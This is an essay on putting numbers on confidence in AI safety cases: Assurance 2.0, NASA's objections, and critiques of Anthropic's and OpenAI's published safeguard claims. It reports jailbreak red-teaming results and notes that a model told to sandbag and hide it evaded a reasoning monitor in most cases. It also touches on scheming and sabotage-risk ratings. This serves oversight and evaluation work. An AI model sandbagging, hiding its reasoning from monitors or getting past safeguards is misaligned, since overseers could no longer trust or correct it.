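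Use after release can also reduce the doubt. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a way to predict failure-free operation from the confidence that software has no faults and the number of times it has already worked. The prediction assumes the worst case for how often faulty software would fail. With 95% confidence and no record of use, the chance of getting through the coming period without a failure could be as low as 95%. If the software has already worked without failure as many times as it will have to in that period, the worst case rises to 98.7%. The method suits aircraft better than chatbots because it requires each use to be independent, and attackers learn from one another. It is also hard to be 95% sure that a classifier has no weaknesses.

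### How doubt accumulates

A developer usually bases its confidence in the top claim on its confidence in the claims that support it. Small doubts about each supporting claim can add up to a large doubt about the top claim.

Suppose an argument has five subclaims, all of which must be true, and the developer is 95% confident in each. The confidence in the whole depends on how the doubts overlap:

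- If no two subclaims can be false together, the doubts add up to 25%, and the confidence is 75%.
- If the subclaims are independent, the confidence is 0.95^5, or 77%.
- If a single mistake would make all five false, and nothing else would make any of them false, the confidence is still 95%.

If an argument depends on five subclaims, each held with 95% confidence, a developer that doesn't know how the doubts overlap can rely on only 75% confidence in the whole argument. To guarantee 95% overall, it needs 99% confidence in each subclaim. The safety case that calculated uplift from red-team hours rested on eleven claims that were not broken down further. With 95% confidence in each, the developer could rely on only 45% overall, and it would need about 99.5% in each to guarantee 95%.

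The argument fails if any one subclaim is false, so these doubts lower confidence in it less when they overlap. The same is not true of errors in the company's two filters.

Adding up doubts also penalizes developers for stating their assumptions. Barrett and colleagues note that each new claim with any uncertainty lowers the total confidence, so a more thorough argument tends to score worse. If the company writes down the assumption that its testers were as skilled as the attackers, it reports lower confidence than if it leaves the assumption out, even though the argument depends on it just as much either way. A reviewer comparing two developers' figures should therefore check how much each left unstated.

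### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and Rushby, of the research institute SRI, developed a method called Assurance 2.0 for building and judging arguments of this kind. Assessors first check that the reasoning is sound, then look for defeaters, and only then put a number on how much confidence the surviving argument supports.

In Assurance 2.0, evidence enters an argument in two steps. A measured claim describes what somebody observed, such as "20 testers worked for 4,000 hours and got no useful answers." A useful claim explains what that means for the case, such as "Novices can't get useful answers." Moving from the first to the second requires a sideclaim, which gives the conditions that justify the move. Here, it might be that the testers were at least as skilled as the novices and tried as hard. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, such conditions are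 often the main source of remaining doubt, so it helps to examine them separately.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a video of a novice getting a useful answer. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself, such as the discovery that the grader missed some harmful answers. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is sound. For example, if all the testers wrote in English, their failure may be genuine but still be weak evidence about attacks in Korean.

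The people who wrote the argument are poorly placed to find these problems because they want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues propose having other people attack it. The team starts with its own sessions, which may include a "pre-mortem," in which everyone assumes that the case has failed and works out the most likely reason. Colleagues outside the team then look for problems, followed by people outside the company. Barrett and colleagues report that an external review of a missile defense system found a risk of inadvertent launch. A participant attributed the finding partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

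Until somebody resolves a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported. The developer can show that the defeater is wrong, change the system or the argument, or accept what is left as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow the last option only if the risk is small enough. A significant doubt is above the threshold for concern on its own, so the developer has to eliminate or reduce it. Minor doubts are individually below the threshold but may exceed it together, so the developer has to manage their number. For example, if people have to review the cases that an automated code checker can't decide, ten might be acceptable when a hundred would not be. Negligible doubts stay below the threshold even when there are many of them.

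Assurance 2.0 doesn't set the threshold, and Barrett and colleagues found no method in it for assessing the risk from a residual doubt. A company under pressure to launch could label an awkward problem "minor." A reviewer should ask for the reasoning behind each label, especially if several doubts have the same cause.

### Turning confidence in the parts into confidence in the whole

In earlier versions of Assurance 2.0, assessors mostly multiplied confidences together or added up doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use, because the resulting confidence is always very low and hardly depends on how the argument works. Their new method, published in December 2025, works from the bottom of the argument to the top.

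1. Check that the argument is sound and that nobody has an unresolved defeater. If either check fails, stop and repair the argument.
2. For each piece of evidence, estimate the probability that the useful claim is true given the measured claim. Multiply by the confidence in the sideclaim.
3. Where one claim rests on a single subclaim, multiply the confidence in the subclaim, the strength of the inference and the confidence in the sideclaim. In an example with 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, the result is 0.684.
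4. Where a claim rests on several subclaims, decide how they are related and choose the formula that fits.
5. Multiply the result by the confidence in that step's sideclaim, and repeat until you reach the top claim.
6. Leave out residual doubts that are truly negligible, or include an estimate of the probability that they will have no effect.

Step 2 requires care because confidence may be high for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a model of software testing whose probabilities they admit they "plucked from the air." The software passes its tests, and the probability that it is correct comes out at 99.5%. But incorrect software would also have passed a third of the time, and the model's assumptions already imply a 98.5% probability of correctness before any tests, so the tests add only one percentage point. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend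 also comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. If a red team would probably have found nothing whether or not the claim was true, then finding nothing is weak evidence, however confident the company is afterwards.

Step 4 is the most important step in the method. In the table, the confidence in the three subclaims is always 90%, 85% and 80%, and only the relationship between them changes.

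| How the subclaims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and nothing is known about how they overlap | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, using the confidence in each given the earlier ones (here 90%, 89% and 95%) | 76% |
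| Each covers a separate part of the problem | Take an average, weighted by the importance of the parts | 85% with equal weights |
| They all address the same concerns | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each gives an independent reason to believe the parent claim | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three estimates can therefore produce a confidence anywhere from 55% to 99.7%. An assessor who wanted a good result could get one just by choosing a favorable formula.

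Averaging the confidence in each subclaim is often wrong for safeguards, although it is the most tempting choice. Suppose the company divides attacks into plain requests, known jailbreaks and new jailbreaks, and argues that its safeguards stop each kind. If exactly one attack will arrive, and each kind is weighted by the chance that the attack is of that kind, the average gives the probability of stopping it. But if the claim is that none of the three kinds works, all three subclaims have to be true, and the guaranteed confidence is 55%. Attackers look for the weakest route, so a strong defense against plain requests doesn't make up for a weak one against new jailbreaks.

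Multiplying doubts needs similar caution. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, an assessor is 95% confident in a claim because of testing and 90% confident because of static analysis, in which a program examines the code without running it. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, and the confidence is 99.5%. But the assessor is only 90% confident that they are independent and diverse enough, which reduces the overall confidence to 0.995 × 0.90, or just under 90%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, even though the assessor has more evidence.

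Confidence drops because the method assumes the combined evidence gives the claim no support if the two sources are not independent. But testing would still support the claim at 95%, so a better estimate would be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. Whenever adding good evidence lowers the total, the assessor should check what the formula assumes about a failed sideclaim.

For subclaims with more complicated connections, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of how uncertain facts affect each other, with probabilities attached. In their testing model, the software and the procedure for judging test results depend on the same specification, so a mistake in the specification can cause errors in both. When they added a check on how testable the specification was, the chance that incorrect software would pass fell from 33% to 13%. The company could draw a similar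 network for its red-team exercise, where misunderstanding the threat might affect both the classifier's training and the grading of the answers.

### A trial on a cyber misuse argument

Barrett and colleagues tried the earlier version of Assurance 2.0 on an AI safety case template by Goemans and colleagues, which is used to argue that a model is too weak to help with cyberattacks. The template does not rule out new kinds of attack that nobody can test for in advance, so Barrett and colleagues used hypothetical details to expand the part of the argument that deals with those attacks. The claim in that part is that the developer will detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days.

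The claim's three subclaims are that monitoring detects any new attack within a day, that staff update the safety case within another five days, and that the company shuts the model down within a day of the top safety claim becoming false. Each rests on evidence and a sideclaim, and a further sideclaim is that the three activities follow each other without delay. That makes seven probabilities, which Barrett and colleagues made up for illustration.

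| Part of the argument | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the sideclaim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Update within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Shutdown within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| No delay between the three | | 0.8 | |

Multiplying the seven probabilities gives about 17%. The more conservative method guarantees no confidence at all, because the doubts add up to 150%. For a confidence of 95%, each probability would have to be about 99.3%, and this is only a fragment of a much larger case. Barrett and colleagues think such figures would be extremely hard to reach where experts have to predict what people will do, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model.

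Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example with their new method and concluded that multiplication is exactly right here, because each activity depends on the success of the one before. They got 22%, leaving out the sideclaim about delays. The new method can therefore help when an argument has several independent lines of support, but not when every step of a plan has to work.

Barrett and colleagues also looked for a better source of probabilities than one person's guess. They adapted the Delphi method, an established way of polling experts in rounds, in which the experts see a summary of the group's answers each time and can revise their own. Instead of human experts, they polled 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each assigned a role such as economist or policy analyst. The polling ended when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points, or after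 five rounds. In calculating the final figure, they gave more weight to "experts" whose answers had changed less between rounds.

They first tested the system on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended and with known answers. The system was better calibrated on this set than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its stated probabilities more closely matched how often things happened. They then asked it how likely eight of the template's defeaters were to hold up. It gave estimates of 62% to 73% for seven of them, including that developers have reasons not to shut a model down and that serious attacks may stay secret. It gave 19% for the eighth, that models scheme to get around fine-tuning. Ten repeat runs gave similar results, with standard deviations of four to seven points.

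Repeatability is an advantage, as Barrett and colleagues say, because an outsider can rerun the procedure, but it is not evidence that the estimates are accurate. Fifty copies of one model share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes, whatever roles they play. Seven quite different doubts also got nearly the same estimate, which is suspicious. The estimates may reflect only that each objection sounded plausible. Success on Metaculus questions offers limited reassurance, because those answers could be checked, but nobody can look up whether an evaluation missed a model's real abilities.

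If the estimates were taken literally and the eight defeaters were independent, there would be only about a 1 in 3,700 chance that none of them held up. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the safety case to deal with most of them, and under Assurance 2.0 nobody would calculate confidence in the top claim until then. They conclude that quantifying confidence is hard, but that trying to do so can improve the case. They advise using the numbers for comparisons, not as a trusted measure of confidence in the whole argument. Bloomfield and Rushby had taken the same position on the earlier method.

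### NASA's objections

The most thorough criticism of such numbers comes from NASA, where Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve techniques from fifteen papers in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Most of the papers supported their technique with an example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, changed the details, and checked whether the answers were still plausible. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for the purpose.

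Several techniques can give an argument a high score even when some of its evidence is bad, because the good evidence outweighs it. In one counterexample, an argument covers 21 hazards, and the evidence that the system deals with one of them is terrible. The score for safety falls only from 0.80 to 0.77, so the argument still passes. Graydon and Holloway then combined 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The score dropped to 0.08. A developer could therefore pass or fail depending on how it divided its list of hazards.

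Another technique gave nearly the same result even when a premise the argument depended on was almost certainly false. The original example assumed 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete and gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. Raising confidence in the list to 99.9% gave 90.0%, and lowering it to 0.1% still gave 86.4%. In a safeguards argument, this would be like lowering confidence by only about three points after learning that the company had almost certainly overlooked other routes to an attack.

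In a third case, a questionnaire asked whether the people who compiled and checked a hazard log were independent, had attended the right workshops, and had information about their competence on file. Two engineers known to be incompetent could still score very highly, because a record of their incompetence would count as information about their competence.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer these objections mainly by pointing to the order of work in Assurance 2.0, where assessors check that the argument is sound before they calculate a score. During that check, an assessor would notice terrible evidence for one hazard, or a list of hazards that is almost certainly incomplete, and would stop there. For less extreme cases, their method accounts for doubt about the list more sensibly, by multiplying confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the list. If confidence in the subclaims is 90%, the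 total is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and 89.9% when it is 99.9%.

Their reply about dividing up the hazards is less complete. Two subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50% have an average of 72.5%. If the assessor splits the stronger one into ten parts and gives each 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because problems usually divide naturally and an assessor would have less confidence in smaller parts of the evidence. Weighting the parts by their share of the risk would solve the problem more reliably, since the ten parts would then have the same total weight as the original. But an ambitious developer could still choose the weights to suit itself.

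Checking soundness first also moves part of the difficulty to an earlier stage, because an assessor has to decide whether a subclaim with 70% confidence counts as true. The whole case stops if it doesn't, but if it does, an average may hide its weakness. Two assessors who agree on the 70% could reach opposite results if they use different thresholds for counting a subclaim as true.

Graydon and Holloway's broadest objection was that nobody had shown that the numbers were trustworthy when ordinary safety analysts produced them. The best evidence they found was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey in which 13 of 21 experts agreed that a technique would make assessments more accurate. They suggested testing whether different people assessing the same argument get similar results, whether acceptable alternative arguments for the same system get similar results, and whether systems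 with high scores have fewer accidents. Passing the first test is necessary but not sufficient, since a technique that always reported "medium" would pass it. Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with derivations and worked examples, so it has not yet been put through any of these tests.

Graydon and Holloway also argued that a number can be worse than a verbal assessment if it is no more accurate, because readers may trust it more. Practitioners seem to share their doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite an interview study of how 19 of them gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, and one had a positive view.

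### When a number helps, and when a list is better

The best reason to put numbers on confidence is that they help a developer decide what to do next. Barrett and colleagues compared two defeaters in their fragment: that attacks can go undetected for many weeks, and that executives might ignore the shutdown procedure under pressure. They assumed that refuting the first would raise confidence in detection from 0.6 to 0.85, and that refuting the second would raise confidence in the shutdown from 0.8 to 0.9. Confidence in the seven-day claim would rise from 17% to 25% if the detection defeater were refuted, but only to 20% if the shutdown defeater were, so detection deserves attention first.

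That ranking is more reliable than any of the totals. Because the method multiplies the probabilities, refuting the first defeater raises the total by a factor of 1.42 and refuting the second by a factor of 1.13, whatever the other five probabilities are. The team could be badly wrong about those five and still choose correctly. It needs reasonable estimates of how much each refutation would help, and it should also consider the effort each would take. Barrett and colleagues offer a priority score, which is a weighted sum of the increase in the total and the probability that the defeater holds up, divided by the effort. They caution that the choice of weights has a large effect. With equal weights, the increase contributes little to the score, since it is 0.08 or 0.03 while the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.65.

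Numbers also help where the claim is a probability and the developer has data. The developer can calculate what 299 clean trials support, how much a failure weakens the result even after it is repaired, and how the answer changes if the trials were not independent. A reviewer can check each calculation. A rough calculation may also be enough to reject an argument. If optimistic estimates for each of eleven necessary claims still leave confidence in the whole argument at 57%, the developer doesn't need more precise estimates to know that it is too weak for a 95% requirement.

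A single confidence figure is much less useful than a list of unresolved defeaters to someone deciding whether to release a model. Suppose two developers each report 80% confidence. One tested its safeguards only in English and could test other languages in two weeks. The other suspects that skilled attackers have methods its red team has never seen. The first should probably wait two weeks, while the second may need to restrict access or accept the risk openly. An approver could see this difference from a list of defeaters, but not from the 80% figure alone.

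Bloomfield and Rushby cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an example of relying on the wrong kind of information. Engineers were seriously concerned about how the rubber seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that left out much of the uncertainty. A list of concerns with the seals at the top might not have changed the decision, but the managers would have had to explain why they were setting that one aside.

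Some doubts cannot be given a defensible number. In the cyber misuse argument, the developer relies on monitoring to catch attacks that nobody has imagined. Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess the risk that monitoring will miss one, but Barrett and colleagues observe that this may be impossible when the attack is unknown. If the developer enters 0.6 anyway, that figure will be included in the total and look as well founded as the others. It would be more honest to leave the doubt on the list, explain why nobody can estimate it, and describe how the developer would limit the damage.

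A useful entry on the list gives the claim at risk, what would settle whether the defeater is true, and what happens to the top claim if it is. For the company, one entry might read: "All red-teamers wrote in English. If the classifier is weaker in other languages, the claim about known jailbreaks is false. A two-week test in the ten most used languages would settle this." The developer should also record who searched for defeaters, for how long, and whether any of the searchers came from outside the company. Otherwise a short list could mean either that the argument is strong or that nobody looked hard.

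## Writing down the claim and its confidence

The invented company's analysts have recorded their defeaters and calculations across several documents, but the person who approves the release will probably read only a few pages, and outsiders may read only one. If those pages leave out a step in the argument, the people who rely on them can't question it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published claims that their safeguards were sufficient, and both companies left out some of the steps.

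### Anthropic's claim for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made its claim for Claude Opus 4 in two documents released with the model in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company turned on its ASL-3 protections and lists them. *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the protections against misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are sufficient.

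Anthropic turned the protections on for Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model needed them. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor on some of the weapons tests, and Anthropic was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold. "Could not rule out" describes doubt about the model's capability, not about the safeguards.

Anthropic's policy required robustness to persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic explained that it could not turn this into a precise target because nobody can ground the risk in real-world statistics. Instead, it set out to identify the most likely paths to harm and put "significant obstacles" in them. It acknowledged that other people could read the policy more strictly, for instance as covering unlikely paths too. This helps a reviewer see where the requirement became easier. But Anthropic did not say what result would show that an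 obstacle was too small. An obstacle that takes an attacker 50 hours to overcome probably counts as significant, and one that takes ten hours might too.

Four people passed all eight questions in the public demo, and Anthropic estimates that each needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. The classifiers Anthropic was preparing for release blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 attempts that combined known jailbreaks with 25 biology questions. Because the attempts reused the same 25 questions, they amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent tests, as with the invented company's 30 templates. The same classifiers blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks from an earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for the classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming.

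Anthropic also ran a trial in which 24 novices had up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model plus a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems, and the unguarded model group did significantly better than both. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak made the model much less useful, but warned against assuming the same of other jailbreaks. The difference between the jailbreak and internet groups was not statistically significant, but with only eight people in each, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

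The evidence and the conclusion cover different systems. The public demo tested classifiers for chemical weapons, but the classifiers Anthropic deployed initially covered only biological weapons. They were also smaller and had to flag fewer harmless requests. Anthropic disclosed the narrower coverage in a footnote, yet concluded that it was robust to misuse of the model's "CBRN-related capabilities". For chemical, radiological, and nuclear weapons, the red-team evidence concerned prototypes, and the model customers got had no classifier for them.

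The step from test results to risk is also incomplete. Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most 37 to 73 days a year. Unusually, an outsider could check this forecast by keeping a log. But Anthropic did not show how it worked out the figure. Its tests measured how long skilled people take to find a jailbreak, but not how many people will look for one and publish it.

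It also did not explain how much harm such availability would allow. Anthropic assumed that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak available one day in ten would be available on an average of six days during a 60-day project, and an attacker who had saved questions could ask dozens of them in an afternoon. Anthropic thought that attackers benefit far more from continuing advice than from one long session, but admitted it had no confident view of how likely the quicker route was.

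Anthropic called six other routes, including buying a private jailbreak and stealing the model, "unlikely" or, for theft by most attackers, "very challenging". It gave no probabilities and didn't specify the time period or whether it meant one attacker or all of them. Many people would call both a 10% chance and a 1% chance unlikely. If the six routes were independent and each had a 10% chance of working for somebody while the model was in use, the chance that at least one would work would be 47%. At 1% each, it would be 6%.

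The conclusion begins "We believe". Anthropic supported it with a table that lists measures for each criterion in its policy. For "rapid remediation", for example, the table lists "jailbreak rapid response techniques", which shows that the company has a technique but not whether it works. The evidence on whether it works is in the other document, where retraining on variants of reported jailbreaks cut the success rate of later attacks in stored data from 11% to 0.53%. Anthropic cautioned that it was not declaring "total assurance", but it gave no level of confidence in the conclusion. The closest it came was to call its main assumptions about attackers "highly likely to capture the bulk of the risk".

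### OpenAI's claim for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used nearly the same phrase as Anthropic in August 2026. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its coming model Astra. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI was firmer in *Path to Astra* (2026). It now believed that the model met the Critical threshold and that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

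These two beliefs have very different support. OpenAI has published a definition of the Critical threshold, and it described how Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack. It has no such definition of "sufficiently minimize". It also made the claim about the safeguards while it was still performing a new wave of red-teaming, and published the details two days later, on the day of release.

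Those details are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), whose chapter on safeguards is a public summary of an internal report. OpenAI considered three kinds of catastrophe from misuse: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions. It also considered that the model might cause such harm without anyone asking it to.

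The search for jailbreaks was serious. Internal red-teamers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' policies, which real attackers can't, and one part of the automated search used about 200,000 GPU-hours. The internal searches found new jailbreaks that made the model help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and was still testing them against new attacks. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. A reviewer would also want to know how many hours those companies spent and the results of retesting the mitigations before launch.

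Without its classifiers, the model refused 91.5% of cyber requests in a fixed set of jailbreaks, with a 95% confidence interval from 88.4% to 94.4%. The interval covers only chance variation in a test of one layer, on attacks that earlier models had been vulnerable to, so the 95% is not OpenAI's confidence in its safeguards.

The inference is again missing. The threat model describes whole operations, such as an attack on a power grid, while the results are refusal rates and counts of jailbreaks. OpenAI does not estimate how many attackers would get through or how much the safeguards would slow them down. The internal report informed the leadership's unqualified finding that the safeguards "are sufficient for Astra's public launch".

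The gap is more noticeable for harm Astra might cause by itself. OpenAI relies mainly on training Astra to respect restrictions, and adds a monitor that reads its reasoning and actions. When researchers told Astra to underperform on a test and hide it, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for the previous model. OpenAI stresses that Astra had been instructed to evade detection, and that it breaks restrictions less often than its predecessor. Both points are relevant, but a reader can't tell how much weight the approvers gave to each.

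OpenAI is more precise about configuration. It lists which ways of connecting to the model the monitor does not cover, and where the monitor can raise an alert but not automatically stop the conversation. A business customer can use this list to check whether the claim applies to its own setup.

Most people will read only the summary. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important things to know about the launch. Five of them compare Astra with earlier models, and none of the seven is that the safeguards are sufficient. "Significantly more robust than its predecessors" would be true of a model that stops half of all attacks if the last one stopped a tenth. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card's discussion of the alignment tests that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, a caveat that would have been more useful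 to readers on the first day.

### From "very low" to "low"

In its more recent claims, Anthropic often grades the risk. Many of these claims concern the risk that a model will act harmfully on its own, but the wording raises the same problems as it would for misuse. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the company's models as of summer 2025.

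The grade then stayed the same while the risk, by Anthropic's own account, went up. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* quotes Anthropic's assessment that the risk from that model was "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 called the risk very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". None of these statements gives the range that "very low" covers. If it covered everything below one in 1,000, the risk could rise tenfold, from one in 20,000 to one in 2,000, and still be graded "very low".

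Some verdicts also depend on verdicts about other models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argued in part that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as very low risk. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* similarly observes that Opus 4.8 inherited its risk profile from Mythos Preview, and objects that the card is in places more reassuring than its evidence supports. Relying on an earlier verdict saves work and may be reasonable for a weaker model. But the developer should name the original assessment and list what has changed since, because small increases add up, as they do with a moving baseline.

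*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a cybersecurity-focused analysis, reports that the risk rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". The ratings for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons both stayed at "low", the first with less confidence than before and the second with substantial uncertainty. Offensive cyber had no rating of its own, even though it accounted for more of the changes in Anthropic's report than anything else.

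A month later, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed its assessment to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber evaluations. A reader can't tell whether Anthropic thought the risk had risen or had become less sure of its old estimate. The company would need better safeguards if its best estimate had gone from, say, one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, but it would need better evidence first if the estimate were unchanged and only the range around it had widened.

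A list of claims is easier to question than a grade. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 argues separately about what to expect from earlier models, what the alignment tests found, and whether the model could have undermined those tests. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lays out the August argument in a similar way. One of its claims is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". The analysis also notes that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of one cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 when it published the report. Somebody could resolve that doubt in a few days, but a reader who saw only the grade "low" would not know about it.

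The table lists the main phrases and what each one describes.

| Phrase | What it describes | How well defined it is |
|---|---|---|
| "Cannot rule out" | Capability, and doubt about it | The developer defines the threshold but not the amount of doubt |
| "Sufficiently minimize" | Risk | No amount |
| "1 day out of 5–10" | How often a jailbreak is available | A number, though Anthropic admits it is often unclear which jailbreaks are "highly effective" |
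| "Unlikely" | The chance that a route to harm works | No number, period or group of attackers |
| "Very low" and "low" | Risk, although doubt can also move the grade | No range in the sentences quoted |
| "We believe" | Confidence | No level |
| "95% confidence interval" | Chance variation in one test | Fully defined, but narrow |

### Words with numbers attached

Other fields have had this problem for longer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives its authors a scale of likelihood words, each with a fixed probability range. American intelligence analysts have a different scale, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

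| Word | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Lowest term | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% | Almost no chance, 1–5% |

The two scales disagree, so a developer that borrows one has to name it. Printing the range next to the word every time is safer still. If Anthropic had meant "unlikely" in the American sense, each of six independent routes would have at least a 20% chance of working, and the chance that at least one would work would be 74% or more. Anthropic surely meant something much smaller, but readers have to guess how much smaller.

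Neither scale divides low probabilities finely enough for catastrophes. On the IPCC scale, yearly risks of one in 200 and one in two million are both "exceptionally unlikely", although a company should respond to them very differently. For rare, severe harms, a developer could define its own grades by factors of ten, or state the probability itself.

Both organizations also separate likelihood from confidence. IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among sources as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high, and do not treat the level as a probability. An author can therefore report with medium confidence that an outcome is likely.

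ICD 203 forbids analysts from combining a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks this rule, and a hurried reader could remember only "high confidence" or only "unlikely". An analyst would instead write: "A successful attack is very unlikely (5–20%). Our confidence in this judgment is moderate, because all our testers wrote in English." Under the standard, analysts should also explain what causes their uncertainty and, where appropriate, what would change it. The August change to Anthropic's rating would have been much clearer if one sentence had stated the risk and another had stated the uncertainty.

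### One result in five forms

The form of a claim affects how readers can use it. Suppose the invented company avoids the 299-team test by splitting the attack into two stages. It has 80 amateur teams try to get past the safeguards for 200 hours each, and none succeeds. Another 40 teams attack the replica network for three months with the safeguards switched off, and two shut it down.

The company calculates an upper limit for each stage at the 97.5% level. At most 4.5% of teams would get past the safeguards, and at most 16.9% would succeed with an unguarded model. Multiplying the two gives 0.76%, or an average of 0.38 successful attacks from the 50 teams it expects. Each limit has up to a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so together they hold at the 95% level. The requirement allows fewer than 0.5 attacks. The company could report this in at least five ways:

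- "The safeguards meet the requirement." Somebody has to give a yes or a no, because the company either releases the model or doesn't. But the same sentence would be true if the figure were 0.01 or 0.49.
- "The remaining risk is low." A grade fits in a summary. But an average of 0.38 attacks means a 32% chance of at least one, if the attacks are independent, and few people would guess that from "low".
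- "There is a 32% chance of at least one successful attack." Anyone can understand a probability. This one comes from upper limits, though, so the company's best guess should be lower, and a single figure hides the difference.
- "At the 95% confidence level, we expect fewer than 0.38 attacks." A bound with a confidence level gives both the risk and how far the tests have ruled out luck. Readers may mistake the 95% for confidence in the whole argument.
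- "If no more than 50 teams try, and the replica is realistic, we expect fewer than 0.38 attacks." A conditional claim is open about its assumptions. It offers little reassurance unless the company adds how likely they are to hold.

The third version may also make the company reconsider its requirement. An average of 0.5 attacks corresponds to a 39% chance that at least one hospital or water utility loses its network, and an executive who approved the figure of 0.5 might not have approved that risk.

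The company should put the yes or no at the top, followed by the bound and the conditions, because no single form is enough.

### A statement that someone could check

The table sets a weak statement beside a better one. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Weak version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Our safeguards must prevent cyber misuse. | Amateur teams of up to five, with $10,000 and three months, must carry out fewer than 0.5 successful attacks on average in six months. An attack counts if it shuts down a hospital's or water utility's network and the team could not have done it with the tools of January 1, 2026. |
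| Configuration tested | Our latest model | Model version 4.2 with classifier version 7, on paid chat accounts, with new accounts allowed after a ban. We will release the same versions. |
| Results | Thousands of hours of expert testing found no significant vulnerabilities. | None of 80 amateur teams got past the safeguards in 200 hours each. With the safeguards off, 2 of 40 teams shut down the replica network in three months. |
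| Inference | None | At most 4.5% of teams get past the safeguards, and at most 16.9% of those succeed. For 50 teams, that means at most 0.38 attacks on average. |
| Conclusion | The safeguards are sufficient. | The safeguards meet the requirement if the assumptions hold. |
| Confidence | We are highly confident. | The limit of 0.38 holds at the 95% level, which covers chance variation only. Separately, we see a 5% chance that an assumption is so wrong that the safeguards make no difference. We would then expect 2.5 attacks. |
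| Main defeaters | No system is perfect. | All teams wrote in English; a two-week test in ten languages would settle whether this matters. Teams that can beat the classifier may also be better at attacking networks. Real attackers may share a jailbreak, while our teams worked alone. |
| Expiry | We will continue to monitor the situation. | Six months after release, or earlier if we change the model or classifier, if a universal jailbreak stays public for more than three days, or if we find signs of more than 65 teams. |

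The weak version is true and could describe the same tests, but its wording would be the same if 20 of the 40 unguarded teams had shut down the network. Nobody could name an event that would make it expire, either.

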